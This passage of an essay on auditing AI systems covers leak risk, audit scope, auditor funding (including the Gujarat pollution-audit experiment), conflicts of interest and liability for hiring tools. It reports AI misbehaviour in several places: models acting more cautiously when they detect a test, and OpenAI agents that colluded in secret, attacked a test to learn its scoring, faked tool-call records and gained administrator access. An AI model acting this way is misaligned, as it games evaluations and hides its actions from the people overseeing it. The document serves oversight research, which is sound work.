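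A developer that reviews the auditors' queries might catch a thief, but it would also see the test questions and could train the next version to pass them. The contract could limit the review to a security team that has no contact with the people who build the product.

### What each extra institution adds

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving each recipient did not keep the model private, because a single leak can make a model public.

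Suppose each institution that holds a vendor's confidential files has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n institutions leaks them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 4.9% for five institutions and 18.2% for 20. Averages can hide where the danger lies. If 19 of the 20 had a 0.5% chance and the last had a 10% chance, the total would still be about 18.2%, and excluding that one institution would cut it to 9.1%. Hurel and colleagues recommend a security assessment of every evaluator before it gets access, and this is a good argument for one.

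The employers can reduce the exposure by sending one access team that reports to all of them and limiting how long it stays. These figures assume that the risk is spread evenly over the year and that access really ends on the last day.

| Who has access, and for how long | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 20 institutions for a year | 18.2% |
| 20 institutions for six weeks | 2.3% |
| One team for a year | 1.0% |
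| One team for six weeks | 0.1% |

A single team may be a more tempting target, but even if its risk were five times that of each separate team, it would be safer than 20 of them. However, its mistakes would affect all 20 employers. They would also lose the chance to follow up their own suspicions, unless the team agreed to include their questions in its audit.

Time limits are the cheapest remedy, but an auditor who runs out of time may have to leave the most interesting evidence unread.

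Auditors working in an on-site room can read files but cannot take copies away. They depend on the vendor's equipment and may come to like the people they are supposed to criticise. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating the team would help, though each new member would have to learn the system from the start.

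Secure computing lets auditors run tests on a model without being able to copy it, as hospitals can with MedPerf. It works best for tests that both sides have agreed on beforehand. An auditor who finds something odd and wants to run a different test may have to wait for engineers to build and approve it.

The 20 employers could combine these approaches. They already have black-box access as customers, so each can keep testing its own use of the tool at little extra risk. One team could spend six weeks in the vendor's building examining the training records and the tool's internals. Better security would not protect the employers from a member of their pool that lied about data it already held.

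### Systems that behave differently when tested

Auditors normally assume that a system behaves the same way in their tests as in ordinary use. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They gave models the same tasks and varied only the user's identity, Krywko writes. The differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically.

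Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. An auditor who can read a model's reasoning is therefore less likely to notice when the model has adapted to the test.

One precaution is to make tests look like ordinary use. An auditor of the hiring tool could send realistic applications through an employer's normal account without mentioning the audit. Chiodo favours sampling a model when it shows no sign of having detected a test. Logs of real use have the same advantage, because the tool scored those applicants before anyone planned an audit. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions won't help anyone anticipate new problems. That objection holds for attacks that nobody has tried yet, but logs are good evidence about bias against people who have already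 applied.

The auditor can also compare the model's answers to test prompts and real ones. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of 1,000 test prompts and 3% of 1,000 real ones, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the real prompts might be harder. To check, the auditor could resend the real prompts under test conditions and see whether the answers improved.

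### Systems updated after the audit

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model, the surrounding software and the settings, and users change what they do with it.

One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Automated tests would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as a model's answers to outside queries.

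Auditors first need version records, because without them nobody can tell whether the audited system is still the one in use. The vendor could publish a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, and attach it to every score. The record also has to cover the instructions that go with the model and the employer's cut-off score, because changing either would leave the fingerprint the same.

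Repeat tests can catch changes that nobody recorded. The auditor stores a set of applications with their scores and submits them again every week. If an update alters the score of one application in 100, a random set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that changes. For an update that alters one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 applications to have the same chance. A vendor that recognised the stored set could return the old scores, so the auditor should include some new applications each time. It can get the scores to compare them against by running them through a copy of the audited version that it controls.

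Expiry conditions specify when an audit report stops being valid. A report on the hiring tool could lapse for every employer when the vendor replaced the model, and for one employer when that employer changed its cut-off or started using the tool for a different kind of job. Without these conditions, each of the 20 employers would have to decide for itself whether an update mattered, while the vendor reassured them that it didn't.

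Regular audits would help with gradual change. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for addressing risks from misaligned AI than testing one model when it goes on sale. METR had just tried this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested internal models and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

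### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's assignment after the Hugging Face break-in was much harder. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Both sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

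They also agreed that METR would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a recurrence. Nor would it examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore covers one week in July in detail but contains very little about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

Within those limits, METR had unusually deep access. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and unedited reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered its questions in some detail. But METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems itself.

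The original plan gave METR two days. METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, partly overlapping the first set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report each time. Under a strict two-day limit, it would have had to base its published conclusions on the first sample OpenAI picked.

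METR then checked how complete the evidence was by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. With a sample of 100, the estimate could easily be off by 6 points in either direction, but it is still better than relying on the company's assurance.

Several things remained beyond its power to verify.

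- **Whether the transcripts were complete.** OpenAI stated that it had removed nothing, and METR saw no sign that it had.
- **Whether the agents had altered the evidence.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents also had administrator access to the system holding their messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied them.
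- **Whether METR's own AI assistants were reliable.** There was far too much material to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. One missed a large amount of data, and another failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. About 5% of the agents under investigation were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not exclude the possibility that its assistants had lied.

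Because of the last problem, METR would score low on the scale Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed, which rates auditors on what their AI shares with the audited system. An assistant from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its agents' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version. In return, METR could describe the terms of its work and state whether anything important was missing. METR says nothing important was, except where the report notes otherwise.

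METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any auditor who needs a company's invitation faces the same pressure.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's analysis. METR neither saw the report before publication nor checked its claims. METR's work was closer to an evaluation than an audit because it did not judge OpenAI against a standard.

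### The dismissals

About five weeks after METR published, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites early reports that some sensitive material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done.

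*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

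Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from people with good motives. But auditors depend on employees to answer questions, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. A written list of what staff can tell an auditor, agreed before the work starts, would protect both sides. Legal safe harbours could add to that protection.

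### Four groups of assessors inside one company

OpenAI has since let in more outsiders. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes and the timing of publication.

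The assessors have different assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or their successors'. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Dividing the work like this limits what any one group could leak, but the groups will check each other's conclusions less than if they all studied the same evidence.

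Critics think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and welcomes the voluntary programme.

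Altman was following Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who on 12 September had proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of his company's own risk teams. Evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

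Apollo Research has partly addressed that worry by negotiating an agreement with OpenAI that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withheld a set of training records, for example, Apollo could report this even if it could not describe the records.

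## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it still worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. Most auditors also risk losing their fee, because the company they examine hires and pays them.

### Why payment might bias an audit

An auditor wants more work, and the company it audits decides who gets next year's contract. The company prefers a favourable report, so if it can guess which auditors are lenient, it will hire them, and the others will have a reason to become lenient too. Readers rarely discover that a report was wrong, so a lenient auditor risks little. If all this is true, audits will favour the companies that pay for them.

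Auditors can become biased towards a client without lying. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only the most obvious incentive for bias. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still think future work or access depends on favourable findings.

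Concern for reputation encourages auditors to be honest only when clients need reports that sceptical readers will trust. An honest auditor should be able to charge those clients more, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in a badly corrupted market. But clients with something to hide will pay for an auditor known to be lenient. An employer that needs an audit just to comply with New York City's rule may also be happy with a cheap and lenient one.

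Another reply is that professional rules keep auditors honest. Rules can forbid auditors to hold shares in a client or sell it other services, and can put their licences at risk. These rules undercut the premise that auditors lose little by being lenient, but only if somebody checks the reports.

Liability similarly gives an auditor a financial reason to be honest only if the expected loss from a false report at least equals the profit from keeping the client. Suppose an honest report would lose the auditor a client worth $150,000 in future profit, and a false one has a 5% chance of exposure. Exposure would then have to cost the auditor at least $150,000 / 0.05 = $3 million, which a small audit firm may not have. If regular rechecks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, a loss of $750,000 would be enough.

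Some credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate and others charge investors, so the two arrangements can be compared directly. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator.

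The scheme's regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

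Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. From a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system, which made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
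3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

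The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could measure how often auditors misreported under each system.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

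The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors often falsely reported readings just below the limit, which kept the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. For particulates (soot and dust), they placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

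Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The difference in reporting therefore did not come only from better auditors taking the better-paid work.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which makes the fall sound more evenly split between air and water than it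 was.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but many probably remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore raised the risk of punishment mainly for the worst polluters.

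A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall in pollution. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. I consider the effect on reporting firmly established, but the size of the effect on pollution much less certain.

Roughly 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. The new system did not change that, so even a well-designed audit system gives a regulator no information about companies that avoid being audited.

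### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. AI companies and regulators that adopt only some of the changes therefore cannot assume they will get Gujarat's 80% reduction. This applies, for example, to a company that pays its auditors through a central pool but still chooses them, or a regulator that assigns auditors at random but never checks their work.

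The researchers considered their sample too small to test the four changes separately, because testing every combination would have split it into 16 groups of about 30 plants each. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from choosing a lenient one. Randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements without a decent fee. Without back-checks, auditors would mostly keep a higher fee as extra profit or share it with the plant.

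The results give some clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised it, and they also allocated auditors afresh that year. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors of plants outside the new system reported more accurately after a recent surprise visit to one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check their work at those plants too.

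Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever system an audit fell under, but they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. Higher income alone therefore probably did not make auditors honest.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but their estimate of what plants spent on cutting pollution was incomplete.

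### What governments did next

Gujarat's regulator approved much of the package in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. The changes were random allocation of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. The plants pay the fixed fee themselves, which suggests that the regulator cared more about who controls the payment than whose money it is. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since.

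India's national rules of 2025 are less clear about payment. They bar auditors from having financial or other relationships with the industries they audit, but leave fees to later government guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Companies can still commission audits of their own compliance. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a process for selecting auditors at random, but this would stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors only if it also covered the audits they commission.

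South Korea has tried something similar with company accounts. A listed company may choose its auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for three, though the company still pays. Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their earnings from year to year.

*주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), a Korean-language study of the rule's first three years, found a less favourable result. Audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor, but it rose at companies that had kept their previous auditor for at least six years. New auditors have to learn the business, so it makes sense that a change would help most where the previous auditor had grown too close to the company.

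In the year before the regulator's appointments took effect, abnormal accruals at the affected companies fell from 0.016 to zero, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Companies say this proves that the benefit comes from replacing the auditor, regardless of who appoints the new one. They may be right, because an auditor who knows that a new auditor will soon take over the files has a reason to put them in order.

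The companies also complain about cost. Average audit fees for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to a survey cited in Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. A separate rule on minimum audit hours caused part of the rise, but a company that must accept an appointed auditor also has little power to negotiate. That is a good reason to set a fixed fee, as Gujarat did.

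### Six ways to pay for an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues say that AI companies and philanthropists now fund most organisations that assess AI. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They still want progress by the end of 2026 towards funding models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit.

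| Who pays | Who can still influence the result |
|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee, by choosing a lenient auditor, narrowing the scope or threatening not to renew |
| Customers together | The largest contributors, and customers who need a clean report to keep using the product |
| An industry levy | Companies with seats on the body that spends the money |
| An insurer | The insurer, which may ignore harms it doesn't cover |
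| Government | Officials and ministers, especially if the government buys or promotes the product |
| Philanthropy | Donors, by deciding what to fund next, and the auditee, by granting or refusing access |

Customers have a stake in the audit's result, so they are less impartial than they seem. An employer that has spent two years building its recruitment around a tool does not want to learn that the tool is biased, particularly if it must publish the finding. Customers also have an incentive to let others pay for a pooled audit. If five of the 20 employers dropped out of a $200,000 audit, each remaining employer would pay $13,333 instead of $10,000.

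A compulsory levy on vendors would pay for audits without letting a vendor punish an auditor by withholding its share. If vendors of hiring software had total annual sales of $400 million, a levy of 0.1% would raise $400,000 a year, enough for two such audits. Vendors could still lobby whoever spent the money.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, so it should want an accurate audit. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the company has also donated to AVERI, the institute that lead author Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing. The argument could still be right despite these ties, but the insurer's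 incentive covers only losses it has to pay for. If a hiring tool rejects a woman and she never sues because she never learns why, the insurer pays nothing. Some insurers have also begun to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies.

Government funding also creates conflicts of interest. Mongabay India reports that permits are the largest source of income for several Indian pollution boards, which gives them a reason to keep approving plants. The boards also had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant in March 2025, so many boards could not have checked auditors' work closely.

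Philanthropic funding lets an auditor refuse money from the company it audits, and METR has shown that such funding can support serious work. But the auditor still needs access to the company's systems, and donors may have their own ties to the industry. AVERI, which studies audits but does not conduct them, has accepted donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that these are people who "would love to see more accountability". Others might suspect that the donors want less, so an institute in this position should publish how much they give. Philanthropists are also unlikely to pay for a yearly audit of every hiring tool.

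Gujarat's later arrangement does not require a perfectly neutral funder. The 20 employers could adapt it by making the vendor pay $240,000 into an account that their association controls. The association would draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and pay it $200,000. The other $40,000 would pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the work, and part of the first firm's fee could depend on how closely the two firms' results match. The vendor could not choose the auditor or withhold its fee.

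Such rechecks would be easier for software than for factories, because a second firm can submit the same applications to the same version of the tool, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Judgements are harder to recheck, since two honest auditors could disagree about, for example, whether a vendor's managers take complaints seriously.

Choosing auditors at random also requires a long enough list of qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialist organisations work full time on safety evaluation of the most capable AI. The list could be longer for bias audits of hiring tools, which require more common skills. Where auditors need months to learn a system, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time.

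### Conflicts among the institutions that share an audit

A shared audit involves more people, and some of them may have a stake in the result. Among the 20 employers, one might be developing a rival hiring tool, another might own shares in the vendor, a third might get a discount for being an early customer, and a fourth might have just hired the vendor's head of sales. These conflicts favor different results, but they don't cancel out, because a report that the shareholder has helped to narrow is still too narrow even if the rival wants a harsh one.

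| Conflict | A workable rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A member competes with the vendor | It contributes money and records, but has no vote and cannot read the vendor's files | It still benefits from bad publicity |
| A member or auditor owns shares in the vendor | Everyone discloses holdings, shareholders don't vote, and the lead auditor holds none | Many people own small stakes through investment funds |
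| A member depends on the vendor's goodwill | The contract guarantees access, prices and support whatever the auditor finds | The vendor can still be slow and unhelpful |
| Staff move between the vendor and the auditor | A cooling-off period, perhaps a year, applies in both directions | Fewer experts are available |

Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest stay out of a decision, can change the outcome. Suppose the group votes on whether to include age discrimination in the audit. The 16 members with no ties to the vendor favour it by nine to seven, but the four with ties all vote against it, and the proposal fails by 11 to nine. If those four recuse themselves, it passes. Members should vote only on matters such as the scope and budget. If they could vote on the findings, the conclusions would no longer be the auditor's.

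Evaluators of leading AI models depend on developers' goodwill for access, as METR did at OpenAI, and this relationship can compromise the test. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even a developer that never trained on such questions could use them to pick the version of its model that scored best. An evaluator should therefore disclose who has seen its test, as well as who paid for it.

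Disclosure alone leaves readers to work out how much a conflict matters. Disclosure works better with limits, such as a cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other fields usually use a benchmark of 10% or 15%. To keep every client below 15%, a firm with equal-sized clients needs at least seven, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few leading AI developers for this. An auditor of hiring tools would have less trouble finding enough clients.

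Because experts are scarce, strict cooling-off rules would also exclude people whom audits need. Kahn reports that AI companies often lure away the people qualified to audit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee do a narrow technical job for an audit without leading it. I think this is a sensible compromise if someone else decides which questions the former employee answers. Brundage and colleagues would also let other experts who own shares take part if they disclose their holdings, since staff of private companies often can't sell at short notice.

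Rotation needs more than a time limit. Gujarat's three-year limit failed to stop false reporting, probably because a lenient auditor could easily find another plant that wanted leniency. The employers could also require each new auditor to repeat a sample of the previous auditor's tests and publish any serious differences. The outgoing auditor would then have a reason to be careful, as Korean auditors seem to have been before the regulator replaced them.

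Publishing dissent protects members who think the group was too easy or too hard on the vendor. Unlike the joint review of the 737 MAX, an audit report could state how many members supported each recommendation and let dissenters explain their reasons in a page or two. The vendor should be able to correct factual errors and publish a response, but not rewrite the conclusion.

Manheim and colleagues also propose two rules that would be easy to adopt. Confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not say. Auditors should also report serious failures even if the company fixes them before the audit ends. Otherwise a vendor could submit a carelessly made product, let the auditor find the faults, fix them, and receive a report that mentions none of them.

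### Who checks the auditors?

Proposals for choosing auditors usually start with accreditation. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without the certificate could still do technical work on an audit in a limited role. The group also wants to train academics, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income.

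Gujarat's auditors had certificates, but a certificate shows only that an auditor can do the work. To find out whether auditors did it, regulators also need to examine finished audits, as in the back-checks, and they need to punish auditors who cheat.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The body could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether they reach the same conclusion. The government would approve its standards, but it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies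 for staff.

Such a body could fall under the industry's influence. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose that it have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, and that several governments help appoint and remove board members. American accounting also shows the limits of this approach. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the 2002 law. Listed companies still hire and pay the audit firms that the accounting oversight board inspects.

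An audit standards board sets the rules for auditors' work, and an oversight body checks whether auditors follow them. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly for AI, so a permanent board should keep revising them with input from developers, regulators and people harmed by AI systems. Its standards would cover how companies build and manage AI as well as how a finished model behaves.

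They are wary of standards that companies write for themselves, and say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could let AI developers keep control. But a board also needs developers' expertise and cooperation, so it would face some of the same pressure. Public meetings and published votes would at least make that pressure easier to see.

For now, evaluators are writing some of the rules they will be judged by. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and AVERI, has a useful standard called AEF-1. It forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

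The lack of an agreed standard matters more now that developers have promised outside assessments in the White House accord of September 2026. In November, Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticised the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, while another might set a scope so narrow that the report missed the main risks.

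Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article states, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. Her criticism is still fair, and accountants' rules have long restricted the kind of conflict in her consulting example. But none of her four proposals would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own assessor. Independent quality reviews come closest to what worked in Gujarat, if the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of just reading the assessor's file.

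## Who is liable when a shared audit is wrong

An auditor can be independent, competent and decently paid, and still be wrong. Suppose one of the 20 employers leads a pooled audit of the hiring tool, and the auditor reports no significant bias. All 20 keep using the tool. Two years later, rejected applicants prove in court that the tool marked down anyone with a gap in their work history, and that this excluded many more women than men and had little to do with the jobs. The judgments cost the employers $300,000 each, or $6 million in total.

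### What each party may owe

| Party | To the rejected applicants | To the others in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer | Compensation for its own applicants, whatever the audit concluded | Its share of the fee, and accurate records |
| Vendor | Possibly compensation, as the employers' agent | What its contracts promise, and damages if it deceived the auditor |
| Auditor | Probably nothing in New York or England, possibly something in France | Damages to its clients if it was careless |
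| Lead employer | The same as any other employer | Damages if it carelessly did a job it had taken on |

Employers are in the weakest position. Under US federal law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes women, even if it meant no harm, unless it shows that the method is job-related and necessary for the business. Neither a clean audit nor compliance with New York City's audit rule is a defence. A clean audit may still help the employer rebut a claim of intentional discrimination, which carries larger damages.

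*Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in California against a large supplier of recruitment software, concerns whether the vendor is also liable to applicants. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These rulings determine which claims may proceed and don't establish that Workday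 discriminated.

Courts also disagree on whether older applicants can sue over a hiring method that merely has a worse effect on them. Workday argued that they cannot, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree. The California judge does not, HR Dive reports. In March 2026, Workday asked for permission to appeal early on this point (motion cited in Chang, 2026). For now, whether a tool is lawful for a 55-year-old applicant could depend on whether they are in Chicago or San Francisco.

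Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns that courts may treat a screening system as one "unified policy" even when employers use it differently. A pooled audit could make it easier for courts to do so, because its report would describe the 20 employers' applicants as one population.

An employer that has compensated its applicants will want the vendor to share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal law on job discrimination gives an employer no right to make others contribute. The employer therefore needs a contract in which the vendor promises to cover such losses.

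To hold the auditor liable for a wrong conclusion, the employers must also show that a competent auditor would have noticed the problem and that they would have stopped using the tool if told. The lead employer takes on an extra risk by acting for the others. If a draft report warned that the sample contained few people with career breaks, and the lead didn't pass the warning on, the other 19 would have a grievance against it. The members' agreement should list the lead's tasks and state that the lead doesn't vouch for the findings. All 20 should also sign the contract with the auditor, because if only the lead signs, the others may have to prove that the auditor owed them a duty.

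### Readers who did not hire the auditor

The classic American case on whether auditors are liable to third parties who rely on their work is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares lent Stern money, lost it and sued the accountants.

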